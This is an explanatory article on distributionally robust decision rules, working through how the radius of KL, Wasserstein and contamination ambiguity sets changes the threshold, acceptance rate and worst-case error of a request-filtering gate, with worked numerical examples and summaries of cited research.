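# Distributionally robust decision rules: how acceptance, error and incident rates change with the radius of the ambiguity set

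## What is a distributionally robust decision rule, and what does its radius measure?

A distributionally robust decision rule is a rule for classifying or filtering cases, chosen to have the lowest average loss under the worst distribution in an ambiguity set. This set contains input distributions near the available data, and its radius is the largest distance from the data that it allows. Ordinary training instead picks the rule with the lowest average loss on the data itself. A larger radius covers larger changes in the inputs, but the resulting rule usually performs somewhat worse if the inputs do not change.

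### A gate and its rates

One example of a decision gate is a filter that gives each incoming request a risk score, accepts the request if the score is below a threshold, and refuses it otherwise. Suppose 1,000 requests arrive during a trial, 900 harmless and 100 harmful, and the gate accepts 810 of the harmless requests and 10 of the harmful ones. Its acceptance rate is 82 per cent overall and 90 per cent for harmless requests. Its false-accept rate, the share of harmful requests it accepts, is 10 per cent. The share of accepted requests that are harmful is 10 out of 820, or about 1.2 per cent.

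The false-accept rate measures how well the gate catches harmful requests. It is easily confused with the harmful share of accepted requests, which describes the traffic that reaches the system behind the gate and also depends on how many harmful requests arrive.

Many gates can also abstain, which means leaving the decision to a person. With two thresholds, a gate can accept low scores, refuse high ones and pass everything in between to a person. An incident is a harmful event in operation. The number of incidents depends on more than the false-accept rate. Of the ten harmful requests that the gate accepted, perhaps one leads to damage, because a later check stops some of them and others fail on their own.

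### How the inputs can shift

The trial requests came from the baseline distribution, the one on which the designer set the threshold. In use the gate meets a target distribution, and any difference between the two is a baseline shift. Write X for the request as the gate sees it and Y for the correct answer, harmful or harmless. The joint distribution of the two splits into factors in two ways:

P(X, Y) = P(X) · P(Y | X) = P(Y) · P(X | Y).

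*Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) obtains three kinds of shift from this identity by holding one factor fixed while another changes.

In a covariate shift, P(X) changes but P(Y | X) stays the same. For example, a new corporate customer joins and the gate starts receiving many long technical requests, but any given request is as harmful or harmless as it would have been before. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a model trained on daytime images and then used at night, when brightness and contrast differ.

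A relation shift, usually called "concept shift" in the literature, is a change in P(Y | X). The strict definition also keeps P(X) fixed. Suppose a question about one version of a server program was harmless last month, but attackers have since discovered a flaw in that version. The same question now has a different correct answer, and no statistic of the inputs alone will reveal the change.

In a base-rate shift, P(Y) changes but the distribution within each class stays the same. For example, an attack campaign might double the harmful share of traffic from 10 to 20 per cent, with the same kinds of harmful request as before. With its threshold unchanged, the gate now accepts 720 harmless and 20 harmful requests out of 1,000. Its false-accept rate is still 10 per cent, but its acceptance rate has dropped from 82 to 74 per cent, and the harmful share of accepted requests has more than doubled,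 to 2.7 per cent.

The graph-learning paper calls the difference between covariate shift and base-rate shift subtle. At the gate, a base-rate shift changes the mix of inputs, as a covariate shift does, because harmful requests look different from harmless ones. A designer who sees only that the scores have drifted upwards therefore cannot tell which has occurred. But a base-rate shift also changes the chance of harm that a given score indicates. If a score indicated an even chance of harm when 10 per cent of requests were harmful, Bayes' rule puts the chance at 69 per cent once 20 per cent are harmful.

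Real changes also tend to mix the kinds of shift, and the part due to P(Y | X) is awkward to measure because a direct comparison needs inputs that occur in both distributions. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) instead uses optimal transport to pair baseline inputs with target inputs, keeping the total transport distance as small as possible, and then compares the distribution of answers within each pair.

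### The optimisation problem

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *DRO*, the description of a software library for these methods, state the problem for a classifier in the standard form. With r for the radius, it reads:

minimise over f in F: the maximum, over all Q with d(Q, P) ≤ r, of E_Q[ℓ(f(X), Y)].

Here f is a candidate rule and F is the family of available rules, for instance all gates that differ only in their threshold. The loss ℓ assigns a number to each outcome, such as 1 for refusing a harmless request, 20 for accepting a harmful one, and 0 for a correct decision. P is the empirical distribution, which gives each of the n observed cases a weight of 1/n. Q is any other distribution of cases, and E_Q is the average over cases drawn from Q. The function d measures the distance between distributions. The inner maximum is the highest average loss f can have under any distribution in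 the ambiguity set, and minimizing over F gives the rule for which this worst average is lowest.

In their survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024) call the inner maximisation "nature's subproblem". For a fixed rule, the value of this subproblem is the certificate, an upper bound on the rule's average loss on the target distribution if that distribution lies in the set.

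Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) lies between ordinary training and classical robust optimisation. At r = 0 the set contains only P, and the problem becomes ordinary training, also called empirical risk minimisation. If the set instead contains every distribution on some range of cases, the worst distribution puts all its weight on the worst case. The problem then becomes classical robust optimisation, which doesn't use probabilities and, according to the survey, is often too conservative for practical use.

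In the 1940s the statistician Abraham Wald proposed choosing the procedure whose largest expected loss is smallest, a principle known as minimax or, for gains, maximin. Kuhn and colleagues credit Herbert Scarf with the first distributionally robust model, a 1958 analysis of how much stock a newsvendor should order when only the mean and variance of demand are known. Peter Huber began a separate line of work in statistics in 1964 with his contamination model, which treats the data as coming from a mixture of the true distribution and an arbitrary one. He also coined the term "distributional robustness" in 1981. For decades most ambiguity sets followed Scarf's and fixed a few moments, such as the mean and variance. Very different distributions can share the same moments, so these sets include implausible distributions however much data there is. In 2010 Delage and Ye showed how to use a sample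 to size a moment set so that it contains the true distribution with a chosen confidence. Later work used balls around the empirical distribution, which Ben-Tal and co-workers defined with divergences in 2013 and Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn defined with the Wasserstein distance in 2018. When the radius of such a ball shrinks to zero, the set contains only the empirical distribution.

### Three families of ambiguity set

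The distance d determines what a radius protects against. Liu and colleagues' library alone implements 14 versions of the problem. Three families cover most of what matters for classifiers and gates.

**f-divergence balls** contain distributions that reweight cases already seen. If P gives case i the weight p_i and Q gives it q_i, the divergence is the sum over all cases of p_i · φ(q_i / p_i), where φ is a convex function that equals zero when the ratio is 1. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence has φ(s) = s log s − s + 1, and Pearson's χ² has φ(s) = (s − 1)². These balls work well for changes in how often known kinds of case occur. For example, doubling the harmful share from 10 to 20 per cent gives a KL divergence of only 0.044 from the baseline.

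A KL ball around an empirical distribution P cannot include new cases. Kuhn and colleagues explain that the KL and Pearson divergences become infinite whenever Q puts weight where P has none, and an empirical P has none outside the sample. No radius is therefore large enough to include a request in a language missing from the trial data. Some other divergences, such as total variation, stay finite for new cases, although much of the literature excludes new cases there too. Wen and Yang (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Generative Ambiguity Modeling*, instead search over the distributions that a generative model can produce, which can include unobserved cases.

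**Wasserstein balls** allow cases to move to new places. Kuhn and colleagues picture two distributions as piles of sand. The distance between them is the least work needed to reshape one pile into the other, where moving a grain takes more work the farther it goes. In the most common version, this work is the average distance moved, so in a ball of radius r, a share s of the cases can move up to r/s on average if the rest stay put. For the gate, such a ball includes distributions with reworded requests, requests with typing errors, and a few requests quite unlike any in the trial.

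The cost function, which the designer also has to supply, limits which shifts this family of sets can include. Liu and colleagues' library lets the user permit changes in X, in Y, or in both. If only X may change, each case keeps its old answer when it moves, so the harmful share stays fixed and a base-rate shift lies outside the set at any radius. If Y may change too, the set can include a base-rate shift, but possibly only at a large radius, because doubling the harmful share means moving a tenth of all the probability from harmless requests to harmful ones, and the two may be far apart. A related version, the ∞-Wasserstein distance, measures only the longest move, however many cases make it. Every case may then move by up to r, as in adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly to mislead a model.

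**Mixtures of known groups** can form an ambiguity set. Suppose requests come from private users, business accounts and automated clients, with distributions P₁, P₂ and P₃. The set contains every mixture w₁P₁ + w₂P₂ + w₃P₃ whose weights are non-negative and add up to one. The average loss under a mixture is the weighted average of the group losses, so the worst mixture puts all its weight on the group with the highest loss, and the robust rule minimizes that highest loss. The set has a radius only if the designer limits how far the weights may move from their baseline values. Kuhn and colleagues mention a stock-ordering model that does this with a χ² ball. A set of mixtures cannot represent a change inside a group, such as business accounts adopting a new writing style, or a group that nobody has listed.

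### One unit of radius on five points

The radius r means different things in different families of ambiguity sets, as an example with five requests can show. The requests have risk scores of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, on a scale with no upper limit, and each has a weight of one fifth. The example ignores the answers to the requests and uses a radius of 1.

In the KL ball (with natural logarithms), the weight of the request at 4 can rise from 20 to about 86 per cent, with the rest spread evenly over the other four. The ball also contains distributions that drop three requests and split the weight equally between the remaining two, at a divergence of ln(5/2), about 0.92. Putting all the weight on one request requires a radius of ln 5, about 1.61. Increasing the radius further has no effect, because the ball already contains every possible reweighting of the five requests.

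In the Wasserstein ball, all five scores can rise by 1, or the top score can rise from 4 to 9 while the other four stay the same. The average distance moved is 1 in both cases, since moving a fifth of the weight a distance of 5 also averages to 1.

| With radius 1 | KL ball | Wasserstein ball |
|---|---|---|
| Largest possible weight on the score 4 | about 86% | about 73% |
| Farthest score to which one whole request can move | none outside the original five | 9 |
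| Largest rise in the average score | about 1.8 | 1 |
| The same, after dividing all scores by ten | about 0.18 | 1 |

The bottom two rows show why there is no general way to convert a radius from one distance to another. On the original scale, the KL ball permits a larger rise in the average score than the Wasserstein ball. If every score is divided by ten, which changes nothing about the requests, the Wasserstein ball permits more than five times as large a rise as the KL ball. This is because a Wasserstein radius is in the units of the inputs, whereas a divergence radius has no units. The same radius also has different effects within the f-divergence family. A Pearson χ² radius of 1 lets the top request reach a weight of exactly 60 per cent, while a total variation radius of 1 lets it reach 100 per cent. Readers can therefore learn very little from a classifier's radius of 0.1 unless they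 also know the distance and, for Wasserstein, how the inputs are scaled.

### The radius is not the size of the shift

The designer picks the radius, normally before the gate goes into use. The size of the shift is the distance between the baseline and the target distribution. It depends on users, attackers, seasons and anything else that affects the traffic, so it may differ from the radius. Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, describe the radius as the largest departure that the method treats as plausible. A small radius may leave the target distribution outside the set, and a large one makes the rule more conservative.

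The certificate holds if the target distribution lies inside the set, but it may be far above the actual error because the real shift need not be the worst one of its size. If the target lies outside the set, the certificate gives no guarantee, though the rule may still do well.

Much of the theory uses the radius for a different purpose, which is to allow for the gap between a finite sample and the distribution it came from. Used this way, DRO is a remedy for overfitting. Li and colleagues point out that most existing guarantees require the radius to shrink to zero as the sample grows. With a million trial requests it would be tiny, but an attack campaign next month could still double the harmful share. A radius meant to cover such a campaign has to stay large no matter how many baseline cases there are.

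It helps, then, to follow four quantities separately as the radius grows: the certificate, the baseline error, the target error and the acceptance rate.

Only the certificate has to rise, or at least cannot fall. Every distribution in a small ball also belongs to the larger ball around the same centre, so the search for the worst one has more to choose from. This is true for a fixed rule, and it remains true when the designer picks a new best rule at each radius. The gate from the trial can serve as an example. It decided 100 of the 1,000 requests wrongly (90 harmless ones refused and 10 harmful ones accepted), an error rate of 10 per cent. Chen, Berrett and colleagues (2026), in *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets*, set out the worst cases for two simple sets. In Huber's contamination model a fraction ε of the cases can be anything, and the worst average loss is (1 − ε) times the baseline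 average plus ε times the largest possible loss. With ε at 5 per cent, the gate's worst-case error rate is 14.5 per cent. A total variation ball of the same radius also allows the removal of the cases with the lowest loss, and the figure becomes 15 per cent. At twice the radius it would be 20 per cent. All this time the gate is the same gate, making the same decisions on the same traffic. (For a loss with no upper limit, such as money, the contamination formula can give infinity, and Chen and colleagues therefore confine the contamination to a region that holds most of the data.)

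The rule may change a great deal with the radius, or hardly at all. Kuhn and colleagues report a result by Pflug, Pichler and Wozabal that the best robust investment portfolio becomes an equal split across all available assets as a Wasserstein radius grows without limit. For many measures of risk, a portfolio's worst-case risk is its ordinary risk plus a term that scales with the radius. The certified worst-case risk therefore keeps rising after the portfolio has settled.

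Ordinary training minimises the average loss on the baseline sample, so the robust rule cannot have a lower training loss there. Its baseline error on new cases from the same distribution is sometimes lower, because a small radius can act like the penalties that statisticians add to curb overfitting. The target error falls if the added protection matches the shift that occurs, and rises if the rule has given up accuracy to guard against something else.

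The acceptance rate depends on how the loss weights each kind of mistake. When the loss is much larger for accepting a harmful request than for refusing a harmless one, the worst distributions in the set tend to have more harmful requests just below the threshold, so the robust gate uses a lower threshold. It then accepts fewer requests of both kinds, even when the traffic has not shifted.

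## How far must an acceptance threshold move as the radius grows?

A robust gate lowers its threshold to guard against shifts that may never happen. How far it must lower the threshold depends on the shape of the ambiguity set as well as the radius. An example with known score distributions allows an exact calculation.

In this hypothetical example, the risk scores of good cases follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, written N(0, 1), and those of harmful cases follow N(2, 1). The gate accepts a case if its score is below a threshold t, and its false-accept rate may not exceed 5 per cent. If Φ(z) is the share of N(0, 1) that lies below z, the gate accepts a share Φ(t) of good cases and Φ(t − 2) of harmful ones. Since Φ(−1.645) is 5 per cent, the highest permissible threshold is 2 − 1.645 = 0.355, at which the gate accepts 64 per cent of good cases. The two groups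 overlap so much that it must refuse more than a third of good cases even when neither distribution shifts.

### The worst case over a KL ball

Suppose first that the designer places a KL ball of radius ρ around the distribution of harmful cases. The bad event is that the gate accepts a harmful case. It has probability p under the baseline distribution P and q under some other distribution Q in the ball. The divergence of Q from P splits into three parts:

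KL(Q, P) = [q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))] + q · D_in + (1 − q) · D_out.

D_in is the divergence between Q and P among the cases inside the event, and D_out is the same among the cases outside it. Neither can be negative, and neither does anything to raise q. The worst distribution therefore sets both to zero. It multiplies the weight of every case inside the event by the same factor, q/p, and the weight of every case outside by (1 − q)/(1 − p). The whole radius is then available for the bracket, which grows as q rises above p. The worst-case probability is the largest q that satisfies

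q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) = ρ.

Once ρ reaches ln(1/p), q stays at 1. *Robust hypothesis testing with a relative entropy tolerance* (Levy, 2007) derives the same form differently, using Lagrange multipliers. For a rule that either accepts or refuses, the worst-case density is the baseline density times one constant where the rule errs and another elsewhere.

When p is 1 per cent and ρ is 0.041, the formula gives q = 5 per cent. Each harmful case the gate accepts becomes five times as common, and each one it refuses becomes about 4 per cent rarer.

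To keep the worst-case false-accept rate at 5 per cent, the designer has to lower the threshold until the baseline rate equals the p for which the formula gives q = 5 per cent.

| KL radius on harmful cases | Baseline false-accept rate | Threshold | Good cases accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 0.36 | 64% |
| 0.016 | 2% | −0.05 | 48% |
| 0.041 | 1% | −0.33 | 37% |
| 0.148 | 0.1% | −1.09 | 14% |

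All four gates have the same certificate, a worst-case false-accept rate of 5 per cent over their own ball.

The table also shows that the robust gate is an ordinary gate with a stricter limit. A 5 per cent limit at a radius of 0.041 gives the same threshold as an ordinary 1 per cent limit. This holds well beyond the example. A limit on the probability of a bad event is called a chance constraint, and Kuhn and colleagues credit Hu and Hong with showing in 2013 that any single chance constraint over a KL ball is equivalent to an ordinary one with a rescaled level. *Tutorials on Advanced Optimization Methods* (2020) gives the result for f-divergences in general, and notes that the only extra work is computing the new level, which for KL takes a search over one variable.

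A KL radius means little to the people who have to approve it, so it helps to translate the radius into a stricter baseline limit. Ma, Leung and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Distributional Ambiguity via Non-robust Chance Constraint*, raise this problem for business decisions and propose a similar translation for investment portfolios. In their example, a radius of 0.01 corresponds to at most a 2 per cent chance of a return below −13 per cent. The translation is simpler for a gate, and a designer can state the stricter limit next to the radius.

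Small radii reduce acceptance more than one might expect. Ma and colleagues show that, when ρ is small, a quantity's worst-case mean differs from its baseline mean by about √(2ρ × variance). For an event of probability p, this is √(2ρp(1 − p)). A square root rises steeply at first, so a radius of only 0.001 lowers the acceptance of good cases from 64 to 60 per cent. The approximation is good for common events but too low for rare ones. At a radius of 0.041, it gives a worst case of 3.9 per cent for a 1 per cent event, but the exact figure is 5 per cent.

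### When every harmful score can fall

A different change occurs when attackers learn to disguise their requests, which lowers the scores of harmful cases. Suppose the ambiguity set lets every harmful score fall by up to r. On the score scale this is the ∞-Wasserstein ball, which limits how far any score can move. In the worst case every harmful score falls by r, so the harmful distribution becomes N(2 − r, 1) and the threshold must drop by r, to 0.355 − r.

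The true shift may be different. If harmful scores in fact fall by s, the false-accept rate is

Φ(−1.645 − r + s),

which depends only on the difference between s and r.

| Radius r | Good cases accepted | False accepts, s = 0 | False accepts, s = 0.5 | False accepts, s = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64% | 5% | 12.6% | 26% |
| 0.5 | 44% | 1.6% | 5% | 12.6% |
| 1 | 26% | 0.4% | 1.6% | 5% |

On the diagonal, the radius equals the shift and the gate meets its limit exactly. To the right of the diagonal, the radius is too small, so the target distribution lies outside the set. The certified rate is still 5 per cent, but the actual rate is two and a half to five times that limit. To the left, the radius is too large. The actual rate is well below the limit, but the gate rejects good cases that it would accept with a smaller radius.

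Suppose that 900 of 1,000 cases are good and 100 are harmful. Raising r from 0 to 1 makes the gate refuse about 341 more good cases. If harmful scores fall by 1, the change also stops about 21 more harmful cases, or one for every 16 additional good cases refused. If nothing shifts, it stops fewer than five more, or one for about every 74. These figures do not measure how many of the harmful cases that get through would become incidents. The threshold and the number of good cases refused are the same in both situations, so whether the trade-off is reasonable depends on a shift that the designer has not yet seen.

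The more common Wasserstein ball, which limits the average distance moved, requires a much lower threshold at the same radius. Its worst distribution moves only the harmful cases just above the threshold, since they have the least distance to travel. In the example, an average-distance radius of about 0.01 forces the threshold down by 0.5, and 0.03 forces it down by 1. These figures depend on how many harmful cases are close to the threshold, so the baseline probability p alone no longer determines the worst case. *On the risk levels of distributionally robust chance constrained problems* (Heinlein, Alamo and Lucia, 2024) therefore notes that the Wasserstein distance has no direct rescaling of the limit like the one for KL.

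A designer could also use a KL ball to guard against falling scores, but the gate would then accept far fewer good cases than with a set that describes the fall directly. The divergence of N(2 − s, 1) from N(2, 1) is s²/2, so a ball that includes a fall of s = 0.5 needs a radius of 0.125. The worst distribution in that ball is much worse than a fall of 0.5, so the baseline false-accept rate must drop to 0.16 per cent. The gate then accepts 17 per cent of good cases, compared with 44 per cent for the direct set. For a fall of 1, the KL radius is 0.5 and the gate accepts about 0.3 per cent, compared with 26 per cent for the direct set.

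### Rare events, and where to place the ball

So far the ball has surrounded only the harmful cases. Many designers would find it more natural to place it around all traffic, since that is what they observe. The same radius then has a very different effect.

Suppose 5 per cent of all cases are harmful and the gate accepts 1 per cent of those. Accepted harmful cases then make up 0.05 per cent of all cases, and a false-accept limit of 5 per cent corresponds to 0.25 per cent of all cases. With the ball on harmful cases, a radius of 0.041 allowed the false-accept rate to rise from 1 to 5 per cent, a factor of five. With the ball on all cases, the same radius allows the share of accepted harmful cases to rise from 0.05 to about 1.6 per cent, a factor of 33. Under this worst-case distribution, the gate accepts about a quarter of the harmful cases.

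This is possible under the KL divergence because a rare event contributes little to it. Multiplying the weight of a few cases by 33 barely changes the rest of the distribution, and the divergence weights each log ratio by its probability under Q. To keep accepted harmful cases at 0.25 per cent of traffic with this ball, a designer would need a baseline false-accept rate of about one in 800 million. The gate would then accept roughly one good case in 27,000.

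Rescaling the radius fixes this. A change confined to the harmful cases adds to the divergence of all traffic in proportion to their share, so a divergence of 0.041 within the harmful class is 0.05 × 0.041, or about 0.002, overall. With that radius on all cases, the worst case is 0.252 per cent of traffic, almost exactly the 0.25 per cent allowed by the ball on harmful cases. Anyone copying a KL radius from one gate to another therefore needs to know which cases the radius applied to and how common the bad event was among them.

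Heinlein and colleagues encountered the same difficulty in control engineering, where a typical limit on violations is 1 per cent. They call the stricter baseline limit the "perturbed risk level". To compare distances fairly, they took 25 normal distributions, with means from −1 to 1 and standard deviations from 1 to 2, and chose the centre for each distance that gave the smallest ball covering all 25. They then computed the perturbed risk level for each ball when the robust limit is 1 per cent. It is 0.03 per cent for a Pearson-like χ² ball. They report 0 for the KL ball, whose radius is 0.19, and for the Hellinger and total variation balls. The formula above gives about two in a hundred billion for KL, which no test of a real system could distinguish from zero.

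One other distance, which caps the likelihood ratio, did much better in this comparison. No event may become more than M times as probable as it was, so the stricter limit is the original limit divided by M, however rare the event. M was 2.05 in the comparison, so the 1 per cent limit became 0.49 per cent. In the gate example, a cap of five raises 1 per cent to 5 per cent and 0.05 per cent to 0.25 per cent, so placing the ball on harmful cases or on all cases makes no difference to this calculation. However, the centre must have tails at least as heavy as those of every distribution the ball is meant to cover. If normally distributed harmful scores all fall by the same amount, very low scores become more common by an unlimited factor, so no finite cap around N(2, 1) includes the shifted distribution.

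The formulas require a known p, but a designer has to estimate it from trial cases, which is difficult when false accepts are rare. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that a baseline false-accept rate is below 0.1 per cent requires about 3,000 harmful trial cases, with the gate accepting none of them. Conformal calibration, which sets thresholds from held-out cases, is one way to allow for the sampling error. If the KL ball is centred on the empirical distribution and the gate accepts none of the harmful cases in the sample, p is zero and the worst case is zero at every radius, because distributions in the ball can only reweight the sampled cases.

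### When good cases shift too, and when no threshold works

A shift among good cases does not affect the false-accept rate, so a gate with a fixed false-accept limit keeps the same threshold. Allowing for such a shift lowers the share of good cases the gate is guaranteed to accept. For example, the gate with a KL radius of 0.041 on harmful cases accepts 37 per cent of good cases at baseline. If the distribution of good cases can shift within a KL ball of the same radius, worst-case acceptance is 24 per cent.

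The effect is stronger if scores can move directly. If harmful scores can fall by up to r and good scores can rise by up to r, the guaranteed acceptance of good cases at r = 0.5 is 26 per cent instead of 44. At r = 1 it is 5 per cent, which is the limit on false accepts, because both groups may then follow N(1, 1) and the gate has to accept the same share of each.

The threshold may not need to move at all if the designer weighs the two kinds of mistake against each other instead of fixing a limit on one. Suppose both kinds count equally, good and harmful cases are equally common, and the scores of each group can move towards the other by up to r. The best threshold is then 1, halfway between the two means, for any r below 1, although the certificate gets worse as r grows.

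With some ambiguity sets, no usable threshold remains once the radius reaches a certain finite size. The clearest case is Huber's contamination model, in which a fraction ε of harmful cases can be anything. Those cases can all have scores that the gate accepts, however low its threshold. By the formula that Chen and colleagues use, the worst-case false-accept rate is (1 − ε)p + ε, which is never below ε unless the gate refuses everything. With ε at 4 per cent, the designer in the example needs a baseline false-accept rate of about 1 per cent and can still accept 38 per cent of good cases. At 5 per cent, no threshold meets the limit. The same is true of a total variation ball with a radius of 5 per cent, since its worst-case rate is p + ε.

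A KL ball around normally distributed scores never forces the gate to refuse every case, because some threshold always makes p small enough. At a radius of 0.5, however, the gate accepts only 0.3 per cent of cases. The set of falling scores also never forces complete refusal if scores have no lower bound. If scores cannot fall below zero, a radius larger than the original threshold forces the gate to refuse every case.

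### Huber's robust test

Some gates combine several observations before deciding, such as all recent requests from one account. The classical method multiplies the observations' likelihood ratios, which measure how much more probable each observation is under one hypothesis than under the other. Huber (1965), in *A Robust Version of the Probability Ratio Test*, pointed out that a single ratio close to zero or infinity can outweigh all the others. He proposed clipping each ratio at a lower limit c′ and an upper limit c″ before multiplying, and proved that the resulting test is minimax for contamination and total variation ambiguity sets.

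The proof uses the least favourable pair, the two distributions, one from each set, that are hardest to tell apart. The likelihood ratio of this pair is the clipped likelihood ratio of the original distributions, so the robust problem reduces to an ordinary test between the two least favourable distributions. The clipping limits follow from the requirement that each of these distributions' probabilities sum to one.

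In the gate example, a score x favours "harmful" over "good" by a ratio of e^(2x − 2). With 5 per cent contamination in both groups, the clipped test keeps this ratio between about 0.15 and 6.6. Suppose an account sends three requests, with scores of 0, 0 and 5. The ordinary test multiplies the unclipped ratios and gives odds of 55 to 1 that the account is harmful, entirely because of the last request. The clipped test limits the last request's ratio to 6.6 and gives odds of 6.6 to 1 that the account is good. Which result is better depends on whether the extreme request is noise or the attack itself. Huber recognised this difficulty, noting that a discordant minority may be a prime source of information.

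As ε grows, the two clips move towards 1, and when they meet, observations provide no evidence for either hypothesis. For total variation balls, Saha and Ramdas (2024), in *Huber-robust likelihood ratio tests for composite nulls and alternatives*, state that the radius must be less than half the total variation distance between the two hypotheses, because otherwise the balls overlap and no useful test exists. The good and harmful distributions in the example are 0.68 apart, so the limit is 0.34. The contamination sets are smaller and meet at a larger radius, about 0.41. For KL balls, Levy gives the limit as the divergence of the distribution midway between the two hypotheses from either of them, which is exactly 0.5 in the example. Past these radii, more data does not help, because the same distribution could have produced all of it under either hypothesis.

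The two balls can have different radii, and *From Asymptotic to Finite-Sample Minimax Robust Hypothesis Testing* (2026) derives least favourable pairs for total variation balls of this kind. Unequal radii suit a gate whose designer has plenty of good cases to learn from but knows little about future attacks. In the example, the two radii must sum to less than 0.68 to keep the balls from overlapping.

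Well before the ambiguity sets meet, the worst-case guarantee can become poor, and a better rule may improve it very little. Levy worked out the best rule for the worst case with two equally likely hypotheses, the same separation as in the example and a KL radius of 0.1. On the gate's scale, the rule accepts scores below 0.39, refuses scores above 1.61, and refuses scores in between with a probability that rises steadily from zero to one. An ordinary threshold at 1 has a baseline error rate of 15.9 per cent, which can rise to 34 per cent by the worst-case formula. Levy's rule lowers the worst case to 32 per cent but raises the baseline error rate to 17.3 per cent. He calls the worst-case loss of performance "rather spectacular", but adds that it does not indicate what happens under milder shifts.

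Huber's paper does not explain how to choose the test's cut-offs to keep one kind of error below a chosen limit. Saha and Ramdas modify the test so that it stays within such a limit, even if the corruption of each observation depends on the earlier ones, and the user can stop collecting data at any time. For a gate that must not falsely clear harmful accounts, "harmful" would be the hypothesis that the test rejects only on strong evidence.

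All these tests need a value for ε, and a nearly correct value may not be good enough. Vallinayagam, Pensia and Jog (2026), in *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing*, study how many observations a test needs before its two worst-case error rates add up to at most one tenth. They construct pairs of distributions for which this number jumps by a polynomial factor when ε rises by a vanishingly small proportion. They also construct a case in which a test built for slightly too little contamination does no better than guessing, with error rates that add up to nearly 1 as the data grows. These results show that such cases exist, using distributions with three possible outcomes. The threshold of the gate with normal scores, by contrast, moves smoothly with r. They also prove that changes in ε of the order of ε² alter the number of observations by at most a constant factor,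 but a designer who knows ε only to the nearest per cent cannot assume that precision.

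## When does a larger radius change the trained classifier, and when does it leave it as it was?

With a fixed limit on false accepts, a larger radius usually requires a lower threshold. Designers train most classifiers without such a limit, by minimizing the worst-case loss. A larger radius cannot lower that loss for any classifier, but it changes which classifier is chosen only if it changes their ranking. With one common combination of loss and ambiguity set, the ranking never changes.

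### Free reweighting and the 0–1 loss

The 0–1 loss is 1 for a wrong decision and 0 for a correct one, so its average is the error rate. Hu, Niu and colleagues (2018), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, proved that with this loss and an f-divergence ball, a classifier's worst-case error increases with its baseline error. The classifier with the lowest baseline error therefore also has the lowest worst-case error at every radius, until that worst-case error reaches 100 per cent and all classifiers tie.

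The result has a short proof. Let p be a classifier's baseline error rate. As in the KL ball around the harmful cases, the worst distribution multiplies the weights of all wrongly decided cases by one factor and all other weights by another. This holds for any convex φ, so the worst-case error is the largest q for which

D(q, p) = p · φ(q/p) + (1 − p) · φ((1 − q)/(1 − p)) ≤ r.

This formula depends on the classifier only through p. If q is below 1, a classifier with a higher baseline error p′ > p also has a worst-case error above q. When p′ is at least q, this holds because a positive radius always allows some increase. When p′ lies between p and q, it equals (1 − t)p + tq for some t between 0 and 1. D is convex in its second argument and D(q, q) = 0, so D(q, p′) ≤ (1 − t) · D(q, p) < r. The classifier can therefore reach an error of q without using the whole radius, and the remainder allows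 a higher error.

For example, two classifiers with baseline errors of 5 and 8 per cent have worst-case errors of about 17 and 23 per cent at a KL radius of 0.1, and about 56 and 64 per cent at a radius of 1. The worst-case error reaches 100 per cent at a radius of 2.5 for the weaker classifier and 3.0 for the better one.

The theorem applies to any two classifiers, however complex, and to a finite sample as well as a known distribution. It requires a ball that allows any reweighting of individual pairs of input and answer, and a loss with only two values. The second condition matters for gates because a false accept and a false refusal can have different losses. The gate from the trial refused 90 harmless requests and accepted 10 harmful ones out of 1,000. If a false accept has a loss of 20 and a false refusal has a loss of 1, the gate's average loss is 0.29. A stricter gate that refuses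 250 harmless requests and accepts 3 harmful ones has an average loss of 0.31, so ordinary training selects the trial gate. At a KL radius of only 0.001, the ranking reverses, with worst-case losses of about 0.39 for the trial gate and 0.37 for the stricter gate.

Hu and colleagues call their theorem's result "too pessimistic" because people use DRO in the hope of getting a different classifier. The result can also be read as support for ordinary training, which already gives the best possible guarantee against free reweighting. On either reading, another classifier might well do better on a particular target distribution if the designer knew which cases were about to become common.

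### What happens with the losses used in training

The 0–1 loss is hard to minimise directly, because a small change in a classifier usually leaves every decision the same. Training therefore uses a surrogate loss, which changes gradually with the score. The label y is +1 for harmful and −1 for harmless, and the margin m is y times the score, so a positive margin means a correct decision. Common surrogates are the logistic loss log(1 + e^(−m)), the hinge loss max(0, 1 − m) and the exponential loss e^(−m). Cross-entropy extends the logistic loss to more than two classes.

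Hu and colleagues proved a weaker version of their result for these surrogates. If the classifier can be any function of the input, the true baseline distribution is known and φ is differentiable, then some robust solution makes the same decisions as the best classifier for the baseline. This is because the worst distribution gives more weight to answers with a higher loss. If the robust classifier chose the less probable answer for some input, the more probable answer would have the higher loss. Moving weight towards it would then increase the average loss without increasing the divergence, so the supposed worst distribution would not be the worst.

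The scores can still change a great deal. Suppose a classifier cannot tell requests apart, and 80 per cent of them are harmful. Ordinary training with the logistic loss gives every request an 80 per cent probability of being harmful. Robust training with a KL radius of 0.1 gives about 60 per cent, the closest value to 50 per cent that the ambiguity set allows. A classifier that picks the more likely label still labels every request harmful, but a gate that refuses requests scoring above 70 per cent would now accept them. Anyone who retrains a scoring model with a new radius therefore has to set the gate's threshold again.

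For real training, with a finite sample and a limited family of classifiers, Hu and colleagues showed that any classifier at which robust training can settle is also one at which ordinary training with a steeper loss can settle. A steeper loss gives more influence to cases on which the classifier already does badly. The result holds for any model with a single numerical output, including a neural network. In a KL ball, the worst distribution weights each case in proportion to exp(ℓ/γ), where ℓ is its loss and γ depends on the radius. Training on these weights has the same gradient, up to a constant factor, as ordinary training on exp(ℓ/γ). With the logistic loss and γ = 1, exp(ℓ/γ) is 1 + e^(−m), so robust training at this radius amounts to ordinary training with the exponential loss.

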